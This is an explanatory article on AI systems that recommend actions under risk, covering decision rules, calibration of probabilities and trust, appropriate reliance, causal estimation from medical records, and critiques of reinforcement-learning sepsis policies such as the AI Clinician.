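# AI systems that recommend actions and weigh their risks: calibration, trust and appropriate reliance

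## What a system that recommends actions under risk consists of

Besides forecasting, an AI system that recommends actions compares a person's options, weighs what could go wrong with each, and recommends one. The person usually makes the final choice. Work on such systems combines machine learning with decision theory (the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty) and psychological research on how people take advice. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, but courts, airlines and companies also use these systems.

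In an invented example, a patient on a hospital ward has a fever, and the doctor suspects a bacterial infection. Laboratory results will take two days. Meanwhile, the doctor can watch and wait, give a standard antibiotic, or give a strong one that also works against resistant bacteria. From the patient's chart, the ward's AI system estimates a 50% chance of no infection, a 40% chance of an ordinary infection and a 10% chance of a resistant infection. Each cell of the table holds a utility, which is a number for how good the outcome is if the doctor takes that action and the patient is in that state.

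| Action | No infection (50%) | Ordinary infection (40%) | Resistant infection (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Standard drug | 90 | 95 | 30 |
| Strong drug | 70 | 80 | 85 |

These numbers reflect value judgements as well as medical facts. The strong drug scores only 70 in a patient with no infection because it has side effects and heavy use breeds resistance, and somebody had to decide how much these harms should lower the score.

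### Predicting, flagging and recommending

From this chart, the system could give the doctor a prediction, a warning flag or a recommendation. The prediction would be "10% chance of resistance", and two competent doctors could read it and choose different drugs. A flag would be a coloured mark that appears beside the patient's name when the chance of resistance passes a cut-off. The cut-off reflects a judgement about which risks deserve attention, but the doctor still has to work out the treatment. A prescriptive recommendation names an action, such as "Give the standard drug".

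To turn a prediction into a recommendation, the system needs an estimate of what each action would lead to, a utility for each result, and a risk rule for choosing an action from the probabilities and utilities. The most familiar risk rule selects the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the action's utilities weighted by their probabilities. The expected utility of watching is 0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.1 × 0 = 70. The standard drug's is 86 and the strong drug's is 75.5, so this rule selects the standard drug. With the same probabilities and utilities, a rule that compared only each action's worst result would select the strong drug, whose worst result has a utility of 70, compared with 30 for the standard drug and 0 for watching.

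Hüllermeier (2021), in *Prescriptive Machine Learning for Automated Decision Making*, argues that moving from prediction to prescription also changes what a machine can learn from. A predictive model can be trained and checked against something that exists whatever the prediction, such as tomorrow's weather or a patient's disease. A recommended therapy has no such ground truth. Treating the best therapy as the truth helps little, because identifying it would require seeing how the same patient fared under every therapy, and the records show the result of only one. The recorded decisions also reflect doctors' habits and preferences, which a model learns when it imitates them.

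On the ward, a culture can eventually show whether an infection is resistant, and after a few hundred patients the hospital can check its 10% estimates. The recommendation to give the standard drug can't be confirmed in the same way, because a patient who recovers on the drug might have recovered without it.

### The parts, in order

Simeone (2026), in lecture notes titled *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, sets out the core of the problem compactly. There is a hidden state s (the infection), an observation o (the chart), an action a, and a utility u(s, a). A decision-maker who cares only about the average should choose the action with the largest value of

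U(a | o) = Σ p(s | o) × u(s, a),

where the sum runs over the possible states. The outcome estimates come first, then the utilities, then the risk rule. In the ward example the outcome estimates are simple, since no choice of drug changes which infection the patient arrived with. Often the action alters the very thing the model is predicting, as a price alters demand, and estimating its effect becomes a causal problem.

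The next component is a test that decides whether the system should give a recommendation at all. Hüllermeier separates aleatoric uncertainty ("I know it's a matter of chance") from epistemic uncertainty ("I don't know"). A 10% chance of resistance in a patient like thousands of others is mostly aleatoric, so more data would not change it much. The same estimate is mostly epistemic for a patient who has just flown in from a region whose bacteria are new to the model, and the system then has good reason to return the case to a human. Hüllermeier also allows a partial recommendation, either a short list of promising options or a ranking. Simeone treats withholding a recommendation as one more action, to which the designer can assign a fixed penalty or the utility of whatever the human then does.

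The next part is the display, which may show the doctor only the instruction, the instruction with the 10% beside it, or all three averages. The decision-maker, here the doctor, receives the advice and makes the final choice, and may know of an allergy that was never entered in the chart. The last part is the record of results. It has to include what the system advised, what the doctor did, and what happened to the patient, or nobody can later tell bad advice from good advice that the doctor overruled.

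A real system resembles the ward example quite closely. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026) analysed four trials that randomised whole hospitals. When a clinician tried to order a broad, "extended-spectrum" antibiotic, software estimated the patient's risk of a resistant infection, using models built on the records of 927,008 patients. If the risk was below 10%, a prompt recommended a standard drug, and the clinician could override it for any reason. Among 36,861 patients with cancer, the programme cut days of extended-spectrum treatment by 17% to 27%, and the researchers found no evidence of harm, as measured by transfers to intensive care and length of stay. Clinicians also received education and feedback on their prescribing, so the reduction can't be attributed to the prompt alone.

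That system has no table of utilities, but its 10% cut-off implies a limit on their ratio. On an expected-utility view, anyone who accepts the prompt for a patient just under 10% accepts that missing a resistant infection is at most about nine times as bad as giving a strong drug needlessly. In the invented table, the ratio is about three to one.

Outside medicine, judges deciding on bail may receive a recommendation to release or detain, and airliners carry collision-avoidance equipment that instructs pilots to climb or descend. *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics* (Bertsimas and Kallus, 2020) tests its methods on the inventory decisions of a media distributor that ships a billion units a year. Advice on broader business strategy involves the same problem, with far less data.

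People now ask general-purpose language models directly what they should do. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that roughly 6% of sampled conversations with its chatbot were such requests, and that 76% of these concerned health, career, relationships or money. The economist David Deming told Marketplace, in *what are people using ai chatbots for* (2025), that "practical guidance" was the biggest use of ChatGPT, though his category is much wider and includes workout routines and grocery lists. People seldom state their utilities in these conversations, so the model has to infer what they care about.

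### Two things called calibration

Writers on these systems use "calibration" both for a property of the machine's probabilities and for a property of a person's trust.

The machine's probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the patients given a 10% chance of resistance turn out to have it. Simeone's formal definition groups the cases for which the model gave the same set of probabilities and requires the true frequencies in each group to match them. Calibration alone doesn't make the probabilities useful. If 10% of all fever patients on the ward have resistant infections, a system that ignored the chart and gave every one of them a 10% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help find the patients who need the strong drug.

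Calibration of trust is an older idea from research on automation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust.

A system's probabilities can be well calibrated even when a doctor's trust in it is not, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the ward's 10% figures are accurate, but last month a doctor followed the system's advice to give the standard drug and the patient turned out to have a resistant infection. The doctor has overruled the system ever since. One such patient in ten was to be expected, so the probabilities are calibrated and the doctor's trust is too low. Now suppose 30% of the patients assigned a 10% chance of a resistant infection actually have one. A doctor who has noticed this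 and mentally triples the figure has well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated system. That doctor will also choose better, because with true chances of 40%, 30% and 30%, the strong drug averages 77.5 and the standard drug 73.5.

People can learn this sort of correction, at least in a laboratory. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 participants a brief animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour was most common, with a confidence score. Participants judged whether the AI was right. The dot counts were equal, so only the confidence scores could help. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, level with the 86% reached by a group whose AI's confidence was not skewed. When the researchers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant a probable error, 44% of participants failed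 to learn the pattern. All participants got feedback within moments of every judgement. A doctor waits days for a culture result and never sees what the other drug would have done, so it is doubtful how much of this learning would happen on a ward.

Better-calibrated trust may not lead to better decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites earlier work in which showing people a model's confidence helped them calibrate their trust but was not enough to improve the decisions they made with the model.

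### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the person follows the advice, moves towards it or rejects it. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that taking the advice is the best option. A client can also trust the adviser in general but reject a particular tip.

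Limited evidence suggests that people's trust in a system can differ from their reliance on it. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to AI errors. In that study, reliance fell less than trust ratings did. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, conclude from 22 experiments that trust scores do not show whether people rely on a system when they should. Calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are defined differently, but according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers have measured both by counting how often a user goes along with the AI.

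Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is better than one's own judgement and rejecting it when it is worse. Following bad advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting good advice is called under-reliance. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

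Most experimenters count advice as good if it turned out to be correct. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this standard outcome-graded reliance and reject it. For example, an AI might advise a doctor to give the standard drug to ten patients with identical charts, each with a 10% chance of a resistant infection. If the doctor follows the advice and one patient has a resistant infection, this standard counts nine cases of appropriate reliance and one of over-reliance, even though the doctor made the same decision on the same information each time. Fok and Weld prefer a strategy-graded standard, under which a person should follow the AI when it can be expected to do better than the person would alone. This standard is more sensible for advice under risk because good advice will sometimes lead to bad outcomes.

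Researchers still use outcome grading because laboratory tasks have answer keys and the grades are easy to compute. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for instance, considers only cases where the user's first answer differed from the AI's. It defines over-reliance as the share of wrong AI answers that users switched to, and under-reliance as the share of right AI answers that they did not switch to. Schemmer and colleagues point out that without the user's first answer, researchers can't tell whether the AI misled the user or the user would have made the mistake anyway. Yet many studies ignore the first answer. Raees and Papangelis found ten that used an older scheme, in which a person who starts wrong, gets wrong advice and stays wrong counts as over-relying. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' scheme, which leaves that case out. The same behaviour can therefore produce different rates of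 over-reliance in different papers.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give a definition closer to the strategy-graded one. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from their own. They compare this with the level of an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the same information and always picks the recommendation with the higher expected payoff. If an ideal doctor would side with the system in 70 of 100 disagreements, a doctor who does so in 90 over-relies and one who does so in 40 under-relies. A doctor who sides with it in exactly 70 may still choose the wrong 70, and Guo and colleagues measure the resulting loss separately, as a failure to discriminate between cases. They also measure mistakes by the payoff lost. With the ward's numbers, rejecting the standard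 drug in favour of the strong one loses 10.5 points on average, and rejecting it to watch loses 16.

All this requires knowing the payoffs and the probabilities. An experimenter can set them, and a hospital can estimate them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) observes that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer to grade advice against. If someone asks a chatbot about leaving a job, whether they should follow its advice depends on how much they value each possible outcome, which they may not have worked out themselves.

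## Estimating what each action would lead to

Using the ward's utility table requires knowing how patients fare on each drug. A hospital will usually look for this in its own records, which show what happened under treatments that doctors chose for a reason. Suppose the hospital reviews the records of 1,000 patients with bacterial infections.

| Patients | Deaths on the strong drug | Deaths on the standard drug |
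|---|---|---|
| 400 severe | 60 of 300 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| 600 mild | 2 of 100 (2%) | 15 of 500 (3%) |
| All 1,000 | 62 of 400 (15.5%) | 45 of 600 (7.5%) |

Both severe and mild patients did better on the strong drug than on the standard one. The strong drug's overall death rate, in the bottom row, is still twice as high because doctors gave it mainly to severe patients, who die more often on either drug. Severity is a confounder, meaning something that influences both the choice of treatment and the result.

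A model that accounts for each patient's severity can still mislead a doctor choosing a drug. Trained on these records, it would predict that a severe patient has a 22.5% chance of dying, since 90 of the 400 died. That forecast is accurate as long as three quarters of severe patients get the strong drug. If all of them got it, 20% would die, and if all of them got the standard drug, 30% would. The doctor needs to know the risk under each drug, but the model predicts the risk under the past mix of treatments. Once doctors start to follow the system's advice, that mix changes, and so does the data later used to judge the system.

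Statisticians describe the missing result in terms of potential outcomes. For each patient, Y(strong) is the outcome that would follow from the strong drug, and Y(standard) is the outcome that would follow from the standard drug. The effect of the choice is the difference between the two, but nobody observes both. Computer scientists use the term "selective labels" because past decisions determine which results enter the data. A judge who detains a defendant, for instance, never learns whether that person would have turned up for trial. A randomised trial addresses the problem by assigning treatments by chance. Without a trial, an analyst has to estimate the missing result from other patients.

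### Adjustment, weighting and doubly robust estimates

To adjust for severity, the analyst averages each drug's death rates across the severity groups, weighting each rate by that group's share of all patients. This gives 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 2% = 9.2% for the strong drug and 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 3% = 13.8% for the standard drug. A system that considered only deaths would recommend the standard drug based on the crude rates, but the strong drug based on the adjusted rates.

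The calculation assumes that there are no hidden confounders, meaning that patients in the same severity group who got different drugs otherwise had the same prospects. It also assumes overlap, meaning that some patients of each kind got each drug. With dozens of variables instead of one, most groups are too small to compare directly, so the analyst fits a regression model, which must also be roughly right. The model will produce an estimate even for a kind of patient who never received the drug, by extrapolating from others.

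A lack of comparable cases is easy to see. Only two mild patients died on the strong drug, and one more death would have erased its advantage in that group. Hidden confounders don't show up in these counts. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that no statistic can verify that the records contain every confounder, so a claim that they do has to rest on knowledge of the disease.

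An analyst can at least calculate how strong a hidden confounder would need to be to explain away the whole difference. The E-value for a risk ratio RR is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)). Here the adjusted ratio is 13.8 / 9.2 = 1.5, which gives an E-value of about 2.4. A hidden factor would typically need a link of that strength to both the choice of drug and death, over and above severity. Severity itself has much stronger links to both, since severe patients were 4.5 times as likely as mild ones to get the strong drug and about eight times as likely to die.

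Inverse-probability weighting reaches the same answer by another route. Let e_a(x) be the probability that a patient of type x received action a, and let Y be 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise. The estimated death rate if everyone received a is

(1/n) × Σ Y_i / e_a(x_i),

where the sum runs over the patients who did receive a, and n counts all patients. Three quarters of severe patients got the strong drug, so each of them counts for 4/3 patients. Only one mild patient in six got it, so each of those counts for six. The weighted deaths are 60 × 4/3 + 2 × 6 = 92 per 1,000, or 9.2% again.

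This method needs correct probabilities of treatment, overlap and no hidden confounders, but it doesn't need a model of who dies. Extreme weights are a sign that the estimate may be unreliable. If only six of the 600 mild patients had received the strong drug, each would count as 100 patients, and a single death among them would add ten percentage points to the estimate.

Doubly robust estimation combines the two. It begins with a model's prediction m_a(x) for every patient and then corrects it with the weighted errors among those who received the action:

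(1/n) × Σ [ m_a(x_i) + 1(A_i = a) × (Y_i − m_a(x_i)) / e_a(x_i) ],

where 1(A_i = a) equals 1 if patient i received a and 0 if not. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that 10% of severe patients die on the strong drug. By itself it would put the overall rate at 5.2%. But 60 of the 300 severe patients on that drug died where the model expected 30, and those 30 extra deaths, at a weight of 4/3, add four percentage points and restore the 9.2%. If the model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors cancel within each group and the weights do no harm. The estimate therefore survives one mistake of this kind, though not two, and a hidden confounder defeats it, because model and weights both rely on the recorded variables.

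### Evaluating a whole policy

A recommendation system is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every kind of patient. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a policy would perform, using records made under a different one. For example, one policy might give severe patients the strong drug and mild patients the standard one. The analyst keeps the patients whose doctors treated them that way and weights them as before, which gives an estimate of 60 × 4/3 + 15 × 6/5 = 98 deaths per 1,000, compared with 107 under the doctors' actual choices.

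The arithmetic gets much harder when treatment is a sequence of decisions, as it is in intensive care. A patient's weight is then a product over all the steps,

w = Π π_e(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t),

where π_e is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action in that state and π_b is the probability that the doctors would. The analyst multiplies each patient's result by w and averages, a method called importance sampling. The weighted version divides by the sum of the weights, which introduces some bias but makes the estimate far less erratic. If doctors had an even chance of choosing the recommended action at each of 13 steps, about one patient in 8,192 would match throughout, and that patient would carry a weight of 8,192. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) capped such weights only at ten billion.

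The effective sample size, (Σ w)² / Σ w², is a useful check because it indicates how many patients effectively contribute to the answer. Gottesman and colleagues used a simpler count, the number of patients with any weight at all. They learned a treatment policy for sepsis, an infection that has begun to damage the organs, and evaluated it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 had a weight above zero, and their stays were unusually short, at 3.7 four-hour steps against a normal 13. Even a policy of always doing what doctors most often did left only 167 patients with a weight above zero.

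The alternative is to model how patients respond and run the policy in that model. The estimates are steadier, but in the same study they were so optimistic that they implied no deaths.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn treatment this way is the AI Clinician, a system built from intensive-care records (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*). Doctors use intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, to support the blood pressure of patients with sepsis. The right doses are uncertain, and practice varies widely.

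The researchers cut each stay into four-hour steps and sorted patients' measurements at each step into 750 states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor made 25 possible actions. From 80% of 17,083 admissions in a Boston hospital's database, they counted how often each action in each state led to each next state, and they dropped transitions seen fewer than five times. A patient's survival earned a reward of +100 and death a penalty of −100. The value of an action was

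Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ × V(s′)],

where T is the estimated chance of moving from state s to state s′, R is the reward on arrival, V is the value of carrying on from there, and γ, set at 0.99, slightly discounts later rewards. The algorithm started with a random policy, computed these values, switched every state to its highest-valued action and repeated the process until nothing changed. This is reinforcement learning, which normally proceeds by trial and error. Here the trials had already happened, and doctors had chosen them.

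Komorowski and colleagues built 500 such models and kept the one with the best lower confidence bound on held-out patients. They then used weighted importance sampling to evaluate it on 79,073 admissions to other American intensive-care units. To keep weights from falling to zero, they treated the policy as giving its recommended dose 99% of the time. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommendations.

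The first result looks too good. Gottesman and colleagues convert such values into death rates with the approximation V ≈ γ^T × (100 − 200m), where T is the number of steps and m is mortality. With 14 steps, about the average in the Boston data, the doctors' 56.9 implies mortality of 17%, close to the 16.4% those hospitals recorded. The AI policy's 84.5 implies a little over 1%. Better dosing of fluids and vasopressors is very unlikely to prevent more than nine in ten deaths from sepsis, so much of the gap probably comes from the method of evaluation. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which subjected the AI Clinician to hazard tests, reports an even wider gap, with off-policy estimates of 99.5 for the original policy and 0 for the doctors.

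Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in most of the 500 models from the 2018 results, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. They argued that this happens because importance sampling drops the hard cases. When a very sick patient dies despite full treatment, the death lowers the doctors' score but barely affects the score of a policy that would have acted differently. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) makes the same point about a policy that withholds treatment from critical patients, and therefore reports no off-policy estimates.

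Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that the no-drug score was misleading, since it came only from patients healthy enough to need no drugs. They denied that the AI policy's score was inflated in the same way, because the policy recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. That answers the charge that the system had simply learned to do nothing, but it doesn't show that the patients whose doses happened to match the AI's were as sick as the rest. The reply also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. That leaves 237 states where 5% or fewer had, and in those a single matching step multiplies a patient's weight by about 20 or more.

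Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system and gave the example of a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their version recommended no treatment. This is weaker evidence because their version was a different model, which used one-hour steps and data from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. Komorowski and colleagues also objected, fairly, to judging a policy by one patient. They added that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

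Gottesman and colleagues, a group that included three of the AI Clinician's creators, described a problem with the finding about matched doses five months before the 2018 paper appeared. They plotted mortality against the gap between given and recommended doses and got a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero. A random policy and a policy of never treating produced similar curves, so the shape doesn't show that the learned policy is best. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were small, so the patients with large gaps were mostly the sickest.

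Doctors may also know things that the records omit. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) notes that its estimate for the doctors' policy treats their choices within a state as random draws. If the doctors are responding to something at the bedside, their real results can be better than those of an AI policy with a higher estimated value.

### Learned treatment policies since 2025

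Jeter and colleagues warned that a patient's blood pressure can collapse, be treated with a vasopressor and recover within a single four-hour step. The summary for that step would then show a normal pressure and a drug. More recently, according to Developments Today's *Researchers identify a hidden error in sepsis AI research*, Shengpu Tang of Emory University and colleagues found that most reinforcement-learning papers on sepsis from the past decade, including their own, had misaligned time when preparing the records, so that information from the future leaked into the patient's state. Testing on data with the same error doesn't reveal it. Systems with the error could recommend too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. After the researchers corrected the timing, the learned policy neither raised nor lowered mortality in simulations based on real records.

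The usual fix for the leak is to pair each treatment with measurements from the previous time window, but this can reverse cause and effect. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, studied intensive-care patients whose insulin was adjusted by a clinician after a glucose reading. When the reading and the adjustment fell in the same window, their order was reversed in over 70% of cases, so a glucose spike looked like a result of the insulin given to treat it. The researchers also trained policies on data from 30 simulated diabetic patients and tested them in the simulator, where the true results could be measured. Policies trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician who had generated the data, yet off-policy evaluation on the windowed data had predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than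 the policies achieved. When the original timing was kept, the predictions were fairly accurate. The simulator is simpler than a real patient and its decision times were random, so the size of the effect may not carry over to sepsis.

In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients. They also barred the policy from any action that doctors had rarely taken in similar states, which directly addresses poor overlap. Steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall, provided the researchers used one fixed estimate of the doctors' behaviour for both training and evaluation.

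In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to imitate doctors' doses. The model assigns a probability to each of the 25 actions, the system samples a few candidates, and a separate model trained on patient outcomes picks one. Because the final policy has exact probabilities, the researchers could apply a doubly robust estimate, which put the policy 0.214 above the doctors (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). Choosing among doctor-like candidates also produced fewer extreme weights than letting the outcome model choose freely from all 25 actions. The evidence is still retrospective and still uses four-hour steps, and the researchers acknowledge that staying close to doctors' habits doesn't guarantee enough data on every selected dose.

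Other recent papers rely on evidence similar to that of 2018. *Smart Imitator* reports an estimated mortality of 11.87% for its best sepsis policy and 21.36% for clinicians, with effective sample sizes of 860 and 37,915. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* supports its steroid doses partly with a correlation between a patient's expected return and survival, which would appear under almost any policy if healthier patients have higher expected returns. The 2025 OVISS study projected lower mortality (odds ratio 0.81) if a model had decided when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor, in more than 14,000 patients. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians reading such studies, gives an E-value of 1.46 for vasopressin as an example, and a hidden confounder of that strength is easy to imagine in intensive care.

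Few of these policies have been tested on real patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of this kind from 2016 to 2026. Three included a prospective human trial, two used a simulated environment, and the other 45 relied on past records alone.

### Learning from decisions without outcomes

A system can also learn to copy experts' decisions without estimating outcomes. Farias and Moratori (2025) argue in *Prescriptive Artificial Intelligence* that such a system can't correct the experts' systematic bias, however many decisions it is trained on. Their theorem assumes that the records are independent samples of states and human choices, with no information about which choices were good or what the alternatives would have led to. It also assumes that the model is flexible enough to match the human policy exactly and that the number of records grows without limit. Suppose that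 in some state people usually choose action b, although action a has the higher utility. With enough data the model converges on the human policy, so it also selects b, and nothing in the records indicates that a is better.

The conclusion is correct, but most of it follows from the last assumption, because no method can learn which action is better from data that contain no information about it. The theorem also shows that a larger dataset won't help, which matters to anyone hoping to remove bias by collecting more decisions. It doesn't apply to the AI Clinician, whose records included whether patients survived.

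Farias and Moratori also claim that an imitator can't do better on average than the people it imitates, but this depends on how the imitator chooses. In their theorem, it picks the most common action. Suppose that 70% of doctors correctly give the standard drug to the patient in the ward example and 30% give the strong one, which scores 10.5 points lower. An imitator that follows the majority always gives the standard drug, so it beats the average doctor by 3.15 points. It avoids scattered mistakes and repeats only those the majority makes. The bound does hold for an imitator that copies the whole spread of choices, including errors, which is the version their corollary uses.

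According to the corollary, a system that maximises utility also gains, on average across all patients, at least as much utility as the mistake loses. This follows only if every patient is in the state where the mistake occurs. If one patient in ten is in that state, and 70% of doctors make a mistake there that loses 10.5 points while the rest choose correctly, the average gain is 0.1 × 0.7 × 10.5, or about 0.7 points.

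The paper connects its result to football, where models that predict coaches' substitutions level off at about 70% accuracy. Inconsistent choices or missing information would explain that ceiling better than bias, since a coach who always made the same mistake would be perfectly predictable. A larger problem with the comparison is that the rival system in the proof already has the correct utility of every action in every state, which in medicine means knowing what each treatment would lead to. Farias and Moratori are right that an outside standard is necessary, but obtaining one brings back all the difficulties of confounding and overlap.

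### How much the data improve the decision

Even with good estimates, a designer may want to know how much the patient's data improve the choice. Bertsimas and Kallus propose a measure for this in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*, the coefficient of prescriptiveness:

P = 1 − (C_data − C_perfect) / (C_none − C_perfect).

C_data is the average cost of decisions that use the data, C_none is the cost of the best decision made without them, and C_perfect is the cost with perfect foresight. P is 1 if using the data works as well as perfect foresight, 0 if it adds nothing, and negative if it makes decisions worse.

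Suppose infections across the ward follow the 50%, 40% and 10% split from the infection example. Without charts, the best choice is to give everyone the standard drug, which averages 86 points. If doctors knew each patient's infection, the average would be 0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 95 + 0.1 × 85 = 96.5. A system that reads the charts and averages 92 gains 6 of the possible 10.5 points, so its P is 57%. For the media distributor, Bertsimas and Kallus reached a P of 88% by adding public data from film websites and Google to the company's own records.

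The measure requires knowing, after the fact, what every possible action would have cost. A distributor can calculate this for any shipment once it knows the demand, but a shop that sells out records only its sales, not the full demand, so the selective label problem arises again. On the ward, a culture eventually identifies the infection, and the utility table then gives a score for all three actions, provided its entries are right. For sepsis doses, nobody can compute C_perfect directly, because that would require knowing each patient's outcome under all 25 actions.

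## Choosing the rule that weighs the risks

Even with perfect outcome estimates, what a system should recommend depends on its decision rule. Given the ward's probabilities and utilities, the standard drug has the highest expected utility, but the strong drug has the best worst case. Designers who worry about bad outcomes but don't want to plan only for the worst one can choose from several intermediate rules.

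### Five rules applied to one patient

Let U(a) be the utility that action a turns out to have for this patient, and EU(a) its expected utility, the probability-weighted average used so far.

Value at risk comes from finance, where it usually describes a loss. Stated in utilities, it is the level that the action reaches or exceeds with probability 1 − α:

VaR_α(a) = the largest v for which P(U(a) ≥ v) ≥ 1 − α.

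Conditional value at risk is the average utility in the worst α share of cases:

CVaR_α(a) = (1/α) × ∫ VaR_p(a) dp, with p running from 0 to α.

On the standard drug, the worst 20% of cases are the 10% with a resistant infection, who score 30, and another 10% from the uninfected patients, who score 90. The average score for this 20% is 60.

A probability limit needs a named harm and a ceiling δ on its probability. On the ward, the harm could be leaving a resistant infection without an effective drug. The system discards every action for which P(harm | a) exceeds δ and picks the remaining action with the highest expected utility. Max-min compares only each action's worst result, so it needs no probabilities.

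| Rule | Watch | Standard drug | Strong drug | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 70 | 86 | 75.5 | Standard |
| Value at risk, 5% | 0 | 30 | 70 | Strong |
| Value at risk, 20% | 50 | 90 | 70 | Standard |
| Conditional value at risk, 5% | 0 | 30 | 70 | Strong |
| Conditional value at risk, 20% | 25 | 60 | 70 | Strong |
| 5% limit on the named harm | 10% chance | 10% chance | 0% chance | Strong |
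| Max-min | 0 | 30 | 70 | Strong |

The strong drug ranks first in five of the seven rows, but that is not a reason to choose it, because most of these rules are cautious by design.

Under value at risk, the recommendation changes when α reaches 10%, the chance of resistance. Above that point, the score in a resistant infection no longer affects the result, so the standard drug could score −1,000 there and its value at risk at 20% would still be 90. The rule makes sense when the aim is to meet a threshold, as when a firm needs enough cash to pay its staff and any shortfall would close it. It is a poor rule for a ward because the patients it leaves out may be the ones who die.

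Conditional value at risk depends on how bad the worst cases are, and it changes more gradually. The standard drug ranks above the strong one only when α exceeds 30%, and at 100% the measure equals expected utility. The measure excludes results outside the chosen share, so at 20% it doesn't reflect how well the standard drug treats ordinary infections. A common shorter formula averages all results at or below the value at risk. It works when outcomes vary smoothly, but with three states it would average over 60% of the patients on the standard drug, give 80 instead of 60, and reverse the recommendation.

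The answer also depends on whether the rule applies to one patient or to many. Suppose a hospital applies conditional value at risk at 20% to the average result of 1,000 such patients, whose infections are independent of each other. Good and bad luck largely cancel out, so the standard drug scores about 85 and the strong drug about 75. The cautious rule now favors the standard drug, as expected utility does. In an outbreak of a resistant strain, the infections would no longer be independent, and there would again be a reason for caution.

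Expected utility is therefore easiest to defend when decisions repeat, no single loss is ruinous, and the utilities already reflect how serious each outcome is. Conditional value at risk suits a decision-maker who couldn't recover from one very bad result, provided the estimates for rare cases are good enough to use. On the ward, using it gives up an average of 10.5 points per patient.

A probability limit is attractive when a law or professional duty singles out a harm, or when nobody wants to assign the harm a numerical value. But a tiny change in the limit can change which actions are allowed. The standard drug passes a 10% limit and fails a 9.9% one. The designer also needs a fallback in case every action fails. The 10% cut-off in the antibiotic trials could be a limit of this kind or the result of weighing utilities, and the software would behave the same either way.

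Max-min is defensible when nobody can estimate the probabilities. But it would select the strong drug even if the chance of resistance were one in a million, so a designer has to decide which states to include, for example by applying max-min only to the states in a prediction set.

### Whose values the recommendation contains

Someone has to supply the utilities, which describe how good each action would be in each state. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) calls the work of finding them judgement and separates it from prediction. A bank that knows a card payment is fraudulent only needs to know that refusing it is better than approving it. If the bank is unsure, it also has to decide how much worse it is to approve a fraud than to turn away an honest customer. Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can make these judgements, and that each combination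 of action and state takes effort to judge. Chatbots now routinely guess users' preferences, which weakens the assumption, but those guesses still need to be checked with the user.

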